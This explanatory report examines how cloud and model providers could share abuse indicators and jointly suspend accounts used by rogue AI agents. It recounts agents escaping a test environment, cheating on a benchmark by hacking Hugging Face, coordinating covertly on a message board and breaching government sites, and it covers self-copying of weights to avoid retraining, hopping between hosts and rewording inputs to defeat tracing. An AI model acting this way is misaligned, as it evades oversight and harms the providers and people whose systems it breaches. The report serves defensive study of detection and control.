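# Sharing Abuse Indicators Between Providers and Suspending Rogue AI Accounts Together

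## What would joint suspension involve, and why might one provider not be enough?

Joint suspension, or coordinated suspension, is a possible response to AI agents that have escaped human control. At an agreed time or on a common trigger, several companies disable the accounts that such an agent is using, instead of each acting alone when it notices a problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, such as running code or buying a service. It needs a computer to run on, and the usual way to get a powerful one is to rent it, so even an agent that nobody controls depends on accounts that companies can close.

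A provider here is any company whose accounts an agent could use: a cloud host, a firm that rents out GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), a vendor that sells access to a model, or a site that stores code and data. An account gives a customer ongoing access to a provider's service, and has a login, a way of paying and usually some record of who the customer is. Suspending an account stops anyone from using the service through it, but the provider can keep the data and restore access later. An abuse indicator is data that one provider can share to help another recognise an abusive account, such as an IP address, a payment token (a stand-in for a card number) or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file).

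A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of both its developer and the operator that set it running. Several working together form a rogue agent population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that the population keeps running after its original task ends. "Loss of control" is narrower. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue agent that one host can switch off in five minutes does not meet that definition.

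### What closing an account achieves

The effect of a suspension depends on where the model is running and whose account it is.

An agent may rent GPUs and run its own copy of a model on them, using the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces. If the host suspends the account, that copy stops, however much money the agent has. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that could fund themselves, identifies this as the choke point for an agent that has funds but only one machine. Copies hosted elsewhere keep running. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models copied themselves between test machines, and each copy held the full weights and needed nothing from its parent after the transfer. In some runs the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site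 for sharing models. An agent built on a public model therefore loses little in a suspension beyond the machine and any memory it had not backed up.

Many agents hold no copy of a model. Instead, a fairly small program called the harness sends text to a vendor's model, receives the reply and acts on it. If the vendor suspends the account, the agent loses its model at once, wherever the harness is running. But the harness keeps running, with its files and passwords, and it can call another vendor or a model on a machine of its own. Air and colleagues tested something close to that switch by having Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release, break into a machine and install Qwen3.5, a model with public weights. Opus succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse.

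A rogue agent can hijack a real customer's account with a leaked password or through a hole in the customer's software. Suspending the account stops the customer's own work as well as the agent's, so the provider may do better to change the credentials, end every open session and hand the account back. Identity checks at sign-up don't prevent hijacking, because the customer passed them honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

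An agent can also go rogue while still running inside its developer's systems, during a test or on internal work. No outside provider hosts the model, so only the developer can stop the job and revoke the agent's permissions. The agent doesn't need a drive to survive to go rogue. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, on whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, attributes the motive to training that rewards models for solving the problem they are given by any means they can find.

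One agent can be in two of these situations at once. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal research prototype, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and it was working through hijacked accounts outside the company. Suspending those accounts would have removed a relay and some storage but left the model running at OpenAI.

### Paying for the next machine

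The best-known account of the worry about self-sustaining agents is "The Rogue Replication Threat Model" (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, draws on METR to describe the abilities involved, which are acquiring compute (computing power), copying weights to new servers, and adapting to attempts to shut the agent down.

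Such an agent would need an income. According to Qu and colleagues, its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal the sum of five costs: running the model, outside tools, rented machines and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. An agent has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open a bank account. But a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a cryptographic key, and some sellers of model access and cloud machines already take cryptocurrency.

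Renting hardware to run a small model costs little. Air and colleagues put the rent of a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that can run a capable small model, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in one week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which would cover the lowest rent and leave about $30 for everything else. They also cite a benchmark of freelance jobs on which leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That figure is from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence of what one could earn now.

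Researchers disagree about whether providers could stop rogue AI agents from renting compute. In informal debate, one camp grants that stopping an agent from stealing or swindling money is hard, but holds that stopping it from spending that money on rented compute is relatively easy. A rogue operation has to keep buying from legitimate firms while people look for it, and the more work it does, the more machines it needs and the easier it is to find. Large models make this harder for the agent, because a standard server with eight H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a model with five terabytes of weights would need about eight such servers just to load.

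The other side replies that the agent need not rent openly. It could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, or to front a sham start-up that rents them. It could place its own hardware in ordinary offices or in a data centre that makes few checks on its customers, and split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells so that the discovery of one does not expose the rest. Police have rarely managed to eradicate hacker networks organised this way. Renting openly may not be so hard either. One participant in the debate reported renting three eight-GPU servers the week before with no identity check.

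The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because those who doubt that authorities could find every hidden cluster mostly accept that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply. Qu and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion, that control by cloud companies affects how common such agents become but cannot rule them out. It seems fair to judge joint suspension as a limit on scale, since providers can see and refuse use of the compute they rent out but can do nothing about a GPU in somebody's office. How much the agents that are left matter depends on the model. *The Closing Window* allows that some agents might spread widely while still being far from capable of large-scale harm. It also considers a catastrophically dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, and limiting scale would offer little protection in that case.

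### What has happened so far

An AI model can copy itself to other machines, at least when they are easy targets. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported an experiment with four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three cloud companies. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small public model, on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, copied over its weights and harness, and started the copy, which then attacked the next machine in the same way. The chain reached India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers stopped it there.

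The researchers had made the attacks easy, though. Each target had one simple planted flaw, accessible login details and no defensive software, and the agent knew which address to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that are reachable and vulnerable. The agent also never opened an account or paid a bill. The researchers had rented all four machines, so from the hosts' perspective the activity most resembled a hijacked account.

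Older evidence, by contrast, suggests that models struggle to open accounts. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which models could set up cloud machines but fell short of full replication, struggling particularly with identity verification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave a similar assessment in February. Both assessments may be out of date. On the hack-and-copy task that Air and colleagues set, success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. An agent using someone else's account also does not have to pass the identity check for opening one.

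Evidence is mixed on whether agents would try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials. But the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents worked together to hack a real company without permission in July 2026, coordinating over several days on a shared message board.

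An agent that earns its own money, uses it to rent machines, and comes back after a suspension is still hypothetical. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, and attributed this partly to the difficulty of making a profit.

### Five steps and three hosts

Joint action against such an agent would have five steps: detect, describe, share, match and suspend. Detection starts at one provider, when staff or automated checks flag a suspicious account. This is hard because self-replication can look like routine work at an AI company, where very large file transfers are often followed by the launch of a new model server. The provider then has to describe what it found as abuse indicators that other providers can use. A payment token might work for this, but an internal customer number would not.

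One provider shares indicators of the abuse with the others, and each searches its own accounts for matches. Some matches will wrongly link legitimate accounts to the abuse, so somebody has to decide how strong a match must be to justify suspension. The providers with strong enough matches then suspend those accounts together. They would also need to agree beforehand on what starts the process. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

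In a hypothetical case, an agent has accounts with three hosts, A, B and C, and pays all of them with the same card. It runs its model at A. It keeps a backup of its weights and memory at B, along with a small script that checks every minute whether the copy at A still responds. It has not yet used its account at C.

On Monday, A spots the agent and suspends it. The script at B gets no answer from the agent, so it starts a new copy at C from the backup. On Wednesday, C suspends that copy, and the script opens a new account at A under another name and starts another. A and C both acted correctly and their suspensions worked, but the agent lost only the time it takes to load a model. Moving to a new provider like this, after a suspension or in expectation of one, is called hopping. B could have broken the cycle, but it saw only a paying customer with a large file and a short script.

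Now suppose that on Monday A leaves its account active and sends the other two hosts the payment token and a hash of the agent's start-up file. B and C each find a match, and all three hosts agree to disable the accounts at three o'clock. When they do, the script and the copy it was watching stop together, so nothing is left to restart either of them. If A had suspended its own account as soon as it sent the indicators, the script could have used the time B and C spent searching to move everything elsewhere. Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race that the agents win if new copies start faster than providers take them down, and simultaneous suspension is meant to avoid that race.

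The example is an easy case for the hosts. A more careful agent would use a different card at each host, and it could move to a fourth host outside the arrangement. The hosts' best chance of stopping an agent is probably during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on identifiable machines and has no redundant ones. To act in that period, hosts would need to know in advance whom to call, and most have no such arrangement. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, operators have no forum for acting jointly and no legal protection for doing so, and no standards body has brought them together to create a forum.

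## What happened when AI agents moved through several providers in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Along the way they used an account at a second company and a customer's application at a third. Several companies had part of the evidence, but nobody combined it until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

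The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck tried to cheat. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and they found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

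### The trail from 9 to 21 July

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. The next morning, according to OpenAI's technical report, they began running code in an application on Modal, a cloud computing company for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer explained in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that a customer had built the application to run code and left it open to anyone on the internet. The agents used it as a relay to attack Hugging Face from a machine outside OpenAI.

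That evening the agents found a leaked login in a public archive of text pasted online. It gave them access to a real user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". From 9 to 13 July they kept files there, including more credentials and code for later attacks.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The compromise of Hugging Face itself began on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon the agents ran their first command on a worker, one of the machines that process datasets for the site. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several clusters of Hugging Face machines. By the time the attack ended on 13 July, they had run code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories.

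Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had closed the entry point, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but did not know which model the system used.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Modal's involvement became public a week later. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, notes that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal, and that Reuters first reported its involvement.

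### How two investigations became one

OpenAI made the link partly by luck. Staff following up the alert found a file that the agents had stored publicly at Organization 1, and the file led them to the account. The account also held Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in to its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI realised during this exchange that its own agents were responsible.

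Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigators had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of the internal OpenAI server the agents had used to get online.

The credentials were probably the weakest of the three clues. The agents had found some Hugging Face logins in public, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI took the overlap only as a sign that the two incidents might be the same. The same storage account appeared in both investigations, which made coincidence much less likely. Only the hostname pointed to the company where the agents were running.

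OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, to ask as an ordinary customer whether its data had been affected. The two companies therefore knew how to reach each other. By then Hugging Face had extracted indicators from its logs of the attack, though its public post did not list them. If those indicators already included the hostname, and Hugging Face had shared it with OpenAI that day, OpenAI could presumably have recognised its own server.

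### What sharing could have changed

Nine days passed between the start of the compromise and the match, roughly 17 times as long as the agents took to get from one worker to administrative access. The companies worked far more slowly than the agents, but this comparison can overstate the harm the delay caused. Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems by 13 July without knowing where it came from, so even a match on 16 or 17 July would have been too late to protect it.

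Matching indicators earlier might well have protected OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached secrets stored there. If the two companies had compared indicators on 17 July, OpenAI would have had about two days to stop the tests before that happened.

A warning would have had to go out by 10 July to protect Hugging Face. Providers can only share what they have noticed, and there is no sign that Modal or Organization 1 had noticed anything by then. OpenAI had noticed some signs of trouble. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found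 that agents had taken administrator control of the server behind the message board. The responders took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents had already used other people's accounts outside OpenAI, although the events above probably looked like an internal problem with nobody outside to warn. On 26 May, agents on a different research task used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository and set up a web relay on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if either company had noticed it and told the other, they would have had a reason to compare findings more than six weeks before the break-in.

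Better monitoring at OpenAI might have done more than sharing indicators between providers. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI could have stopped the runs itself, and a channel to other companies would have been useful mainly for warning Modal, Organization 1 and Hugging Face about what the agents had already touched.

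### What suspension could have reached

Even if all three outside companies had cut the agents off at the same moment on the evening of 11 July, the agents would have kept running at OpenAI, with their message board and a route to the internet. Claims Journal reported that the agents were also using paste sites, screenshot services and other web tools. Such tools often don't require an account. In its disclosure, Hugging Face described the agents' control system as able to move itself between public services.

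Even OpenAI took some time to stop the agents. Responders began halting ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Also on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the internal server, and used them to regain administrator access. So when agents are running inside a developer's systems, an outside provider can probably help most by alerting the developer quickly, with enough detail for it to find the right runs.

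The outside accounts would have been awkward to suspend because they belonged to real users. A payment token or sign-up record from Organization 1 would have led investigators to someone whose login had leaked. At Modal, the agents don't seem to have needed an account, since they were sending code to a customer's open application. Modal could have closed that application without affecting the rest of the customer's work. Nolan reports that the agents entered four accounts with exposed credentials but did nothing more than look around in two of them. Suspending those two would have cut off their owners without slowing the attack.

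Providers could have cancelled the leaked credentials without knowing about a rogue agent. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and the Organization 1 login was in a public archive. Providers that searched such places for their own users' credentials and replaced them could have closed both routes before the agents arrived, although the agents might then have found others.

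Any shutdown would also have had to preserve evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions (Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026, summarized in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). If Modal had deleted the application at the first warning, much of that record could have been lost.

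The incident is weak evidence about hopping between providers. The agents used several services at once, but they were looking for test answers and didn't need to rent machines to keep running. The outside companies also didn't try a joint suspension, so nobody knows how quickly the agents would have replaced what they lost.

### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role the day after its own alert, but took far longer to tell the Australian government about an earlier breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

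OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

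A standing channel with named contacts would most easily have shortened the last part of this delay, since a message about an AI agent inside a government system should not have to wait for somebody to check a public inbox. A reporting deadline for members might have removed most of the 29 days. Neither would have helped during the first weeks, before OpenAI found the breach in its own records. The companies' incentives may also matter. In July, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI needed its help to replace credentials. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could delay telling others for a while, and a voluntary channel would not have forced it to report the breach.

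### Later findings about the same agents

*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in September Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, described three further hacking campaigns by rogue agents. Transluce attributed two of them to agents built by OpenAI, one against an Australian government website and the other against Data USA, a free service that presents US government data. It also believes that the same group of agents took over a developer website and used it as a message board while working on test tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had acted against several Australian government websites and said it was still reviewing what had happened.

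In the Australian campaign, Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to websites, blocked two of the attempts. The agents then got into a server used for testing changes to the site. This shows that agents can respond to a block by trying another target, although in this case they changed targets within one organisation rather than opening an account with a new provider.

Transluce's third case involved a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Agents tried and failed to download a file, then began scanning the site for weaknesses. The campaign resembled the other two, but it is unclear whether the agents were OpenAI's. A developer could check a case like this against its records of what its agents did, if the library had a way to send it the times and addresses involved.

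## Which clues could link accounts at different providers to one group of agents?

A clue can link accounts at two providers only if both record it in a form they can compare. It also has to last until the second provider searches for it, be hard for the agent to change, and rarely appear on an innocent customer's account. Few clues meet all these conditions. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a guide for network defenders, explains that the more exactly a clue identifies something, the easier it usually is for an attacker to change. A hash matches one file and almost nothing else, but a trivial edit to the file produces a different hash. An attacker's working methods are much harder to change, but innocent people may work in similar ways.

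| Clue | Who can see it | How long it lasts | How easily an agent can change it | How often innocent customers share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up data | The provider that holds the account | As long as the account | Easily for an email address, less easily for a checked identity document | Rarely for a phone number, often for a company's email domain |
| Payment token | The provider and its payment processor | Until the card expires or the customer replaces it | By getting another card or wallet | Rarely, except among staff with a company card or customers of a reseller |
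| Network address | Any service the account connects to | Often a day or less | Very easily | Often |
| Credential or key | The service that issued or accepts it | Until someone cancels it | Easily, if the agent made the key itself | Rarely, but a stolen one belongs to a victim |
| Hash of weights or a container | A host that can read the customer's files | Until the file changes | Very easily | Very often for public models, hardly ever for an agent's own files |
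| Contacted host | The provider that carries the traffic | As long as the agent uses it | Easily for a relay, less easily for a model vendor it depends on | Very often for popular services, rarely for a private server |
| Timing or behaviour | Each provider, for its own part of the activity | Possibly months | Easily for timing, with more effort for working methods | Often |

### How well each type of clue works

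Providers can start with sign-up and payment data, which nearly all of them collect. Comparing cards is difficult because a payment processor often issues a token for use with only one merchant, so the same card can have unrelated tokens at two cloud hosts. In the earlier example of hosts A, B and C, card data from A would help the other two only if all three used an identifier that stays the same between merchants, such as the card networks' payment account reference. A cryptocurrency address also stays the same everywhere, but an agent can create a new one for free.

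If an agent has hijacked an account, a search for the same name or card at other providers will find the victim's other accounts, which the agent may never have touched.

Network addresses are easy to collect but go out of date quickly. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) studied 45 million addresses used to abuse six Google services during two weeks in April 2015. It found that 66% were active in abuse for only one day, and 62% also carried legitimate traffic. Internet providers keep giving home computers new addresses, and many people can use one address at the same time. A rented server usually keeps its address for longer, but the host can give it to another customer when the first one leaves. An AI provider that shares an address with other providers therefore needs to say exactly when the agent used it.

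Login keys can be much more precise. Customers of cloud hosts often log in to their machines with a pair of keys and give the host the public one. If the same public key appears at two hosts, one person or program probably controls both accounts. The hosts can compare public keys without revealing a secret. An agent can avoid this link by making a new pair for every account. A leaked password is weaker evidence because unrelated attackers may have found it too, as with the credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face matched in July 2026.

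A matching hash of model weights is weak evidence that two accounts run copies of the same AI agent, because everyone who downloads the same public model has the same files. Even a modified model may be common. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 8,608 collections of public models altered to weaken their safety training, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Hashes work better for files that belong to one agent, such as weights it has trained further, its start-up script or its container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run). The host has to be able to read those files, and it usually can't if the customer has encrypted them.

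Contact with the same private server is a good clue that accounts are linked. For example, a link is likely if accounts at two hosts send backups to the same obscure server. Contact with the same popular service is not a useful clue, yet lists of suspicious addresses sometimes include these services. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing on such lists. A provider that automatically suspended every account that contacted a listed address could cut off a large share of its customers.

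Behaviour should be the hardest clue for a group to change, and some defenders hope it can replace clues such as addresses and hashes. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, used two public catalogues of hacking groups to test how distinctive each group's behaviour is. Only 34% of the groups in one catalogue used a technique that no other group in it used. Even after the researchers combined both catalogues and added software, exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the original reports, 64% of groups had no behaviour unique to them.

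AI agents may be even harder to tell apart than human groups, because agents run by unrelated customers tend to act alike if they use the same model and harness. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested looking for habits, such as misplaced emojis in system health checks or a preference for certain domain names. Another pointed out that agents increasingly write new infrastructure for each job, which leaves less for investigators to compare. Bollinger and colleagues rate round-the-clock or inhumanly fast activity as a poor signal because an agent can easily imitate a human schedule.

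Timing could still help providers narrow a search. If one host suspends an agent at noon, the others can look first at accounts that opened or suddenly became active soon afterwards. Many innocent accounts will fit that description, so a match on timing justifies only a closer look.

### Tracing an agent to its account at a model vendor

A company under attack may not know which provider to call. It sees an agent's messages or commands, while the vendor whose model the agent uses sees the text going in and out of the model and the account that pays for it. Neither can connect the two alone. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose that the two sides connect them with a canary, a marker that the agent reads and unknowingly passes to its model. The protocol has four steps:

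1. **Inject.** The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body puts a canary where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a reply to the agent's message. If it can't contact the agent, it has to predict where the agent will look next and plant the canary there.
2. **Request.** The authorised body notes when the agent read the canary. It sends the canary and a narrow time window around that moment to every participating vendor.
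3. **Search.** Each vendor searches its own logs for model sessions that contained the canary during the window. It doesn't show the authorised body any unrelated sessions.
4. **Return.** The vendor obtains a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can then warn, slow down or suspend an account, or pass the result on for an investigation.

The vendor may sell its own model, as Anthropic does, or run public models for customers, as Fireworks AI does. Once the vendor finds the account, it also has payment details and the network address from which the harness calls the model. These could help cloud hosts find the agent's other accounts.

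If nobody is trying to hide the agent, an exact string is enough. In tests with conversations and hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model. The main difficulty was getting codes to the model, because software often strips or summarises a web page before the model reads it. Codes in visible text survived better than codes in hidden fields.

Someone who wants to avoid tracing can have every input reworded before it reaches the vendor, which destroys exact strings. For such cases, the authorised body can use ordinary properties of the text as canaries, such as a topic, a tone or a page layout. It secretly picks several properties from a long list and works them into what the agent reads. The vendor uses a classifier, a small model that recognises such properties, and reports sessions that contain enough of them. Chocron and colleagues tested this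 with five properties at a time:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

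General rewording did little damage except in conversations. An opponent who knew every possible property removed most of the matches in conversations through targeted rewriting, but this also spoiled the agent's information. In a separate test with nine properties, targeted rewriting roughly doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of the names in them. In another test, it cut the agent's success rate on hacking exercises from 39% to 17%.

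An opponent who also knew how many properties counted as a match could avoid detection by discarding every suspicious input. But ordinary text has many of the same properties, so for conversations the opponent also had to discard 84% of the unmarked ones. At that setting, the vendor, which knew the secret selection, found 79% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched only 0.2% of the unmarked ones.

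The tests were fairly small and artificial. The conversations were synthetic. The hacking tests used one small model on 15 custom exercises, with only 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The false match rates are a bigger problem for suspension. If a vendor had 100,000 sessions active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 wrong matches. A stricter threshold helps but misses more of the right sessions. For example, requiring all five properties on web pages cut false matches to 2.0% and detection to 86.3%. The subtler canaries are therefore best for drawing up a shortlist, and a random code that no one else could have sent is much stronger evidence.

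Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run their models entirely on infrastructure controlled by the operator, because no vendor has logs of them to search. This excludes the self-copying agents that Air and colleagues tested. The protocol could in principle have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI was running the model. Hugging Face could have planted a code during the attack and asked the large vendors to search their logs for it. But OpenAI would have needed to search the logs of its internal tests as well as those of its customers' accounts.

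### What outsiders can see

Researchers and governments could also look for rogue agents without access to any provider's records. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of trace, from leaked keys in public code to conversations that users post online. They think monitoring public sources is worth starting now, but conclude that it cannot, on its own, detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They published in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and had no confirmed incident to test their methods on.

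Their interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. Frontier models need so much hardware that only a few companies serve them, and an agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting those companies. But developers everywhere now send them similar traffic, so volume alone is weak evidence of a rogue agent. Whoever is monitoring also needs access to the traffic. Bollinger and colleagues think outsiders would find it hard to spot an agent copying itself across cloud infrastructure, but a regulator with access to providers' records could feasibly do so.

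An agent on its operator's own hardware leaves almost no trace for outsiders to find. One interviewee played down the threat from such agents because models that run on consumer hardware are "really not that smart". This is only slightly reassuring, because small models are improving quickly.

When a rogue agent runs a public model on rented GPUs, no model vendor has its logs, but the GPU host still has a customer, a payment and a record of network traffic. This makes the agent easier to detect than one on private hardware. Providers would rely mostly on the kinds of clue in the first table to find the agent's accounts elsewhere.

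### How often clues carry over between services

Security companies and volunteers have published lists of suspicious addresses and files for decades, and researchers who compare these lists usually find little overlap. Li and colleagues compared 47 lists of network addresses and eight lists of file hashes, using data mostly from December 2017 to July 2018. Among lists of addresses linked to spam, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and attempts to exploit software flaws, more than 97% of entries appeared on only one list of their type. The hash lists barely overlapped, and more than 99.99% of the entries on the largest were unique.

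Paid services have the same problem. According to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), Bouwman and colleagues found that two leading vendors' data on attackers they both tracked overlapped by only 2.5–4.0%. The original study, *A different cup of TI?*, adds that when both vendors had the same clue, one got it about a month after the other on average.

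Newer studies also found little overlap between sources. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 6 million shared records from ten public sources, covering 2014 to 2023, and found that only 4.1% were duplicates across sources. *TIBlender* (2026) gathered clues from social media for a month and compared them with six public lists. Each list lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the clues.

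Low overlap alone doesn't show whether sharing would help. Each list may cover a small part of what the same attackers do, in which case providers could learn a lot from one another. There is some evidence for this. Li and colleagues compared lists of addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses with records from a large monitoring network, and all the lists together covered less than 2% of the scanners the network had recorded. But low overlap may also mean that attackers who use one service rarely use another, so a shared clue would seldom match anything.

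Thomas and colleagues could better separate these possibilities because they had the services' own records. Only 6% of the abusive addresses were used to attack two or more of Google's services on the same day, but these addresses were unusually active and accounted for 5–43% of the abuse on each service. On average, a service could have blocked 14% of its abuse by using reports from the others. However, blocking every reported address would also have turned away 6–16% of legitimate new users.

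The 14% figure is a poor guide to how well providers could find rogue agents. Thomas and colleagues studied infected machines that criminals used for many unrelated schemes. A group of agents may instead use several providers for one purpose and leave the same traces at each, in which case clues from one provider would match accounts at another more often. Comparing payment cards or login keys across cloud hosts would be a more useful test, but none of these studies did that.

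Providers also need to receive clues before they go out of date. Jin and colleagues found that sources shared 72% of malicious web links no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used service for checking suspicious files and links, but shared malware signatures much more slowly. Most of the lists of scanning addresses that Li and colleagues studied typically lagged the monitoring network by one to three days, and an agent could easily have moved to another address by then.

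### Why one good clue may not be enough

Even an accurate clue can flag more innocent accounts than rogue ones, because rogue accounts are rare. Suppose that several providers have 10 million accounts between them, of which 200 belong to rogue agents, and that a clue matches 90% of the rogue accounts and only 0.01% of the innocent ones. A search for that clue would find 180 rogue accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the providers suspended every match, about 85% of the suspensions would be mistakes.

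Now they check a second clue, which also catches 90% of rogue accounts but wrongly matches 1% of innocent ones. If it is independent of the first, the numbers that match both clues are:

- rogue: 200 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 162
- innocent: about 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10

About 94% of the matches are now correct, even though the second clue is 100 times more likely than the first to match an innocent account. Paine and colleagues recommend combining weak clues for the same reason.

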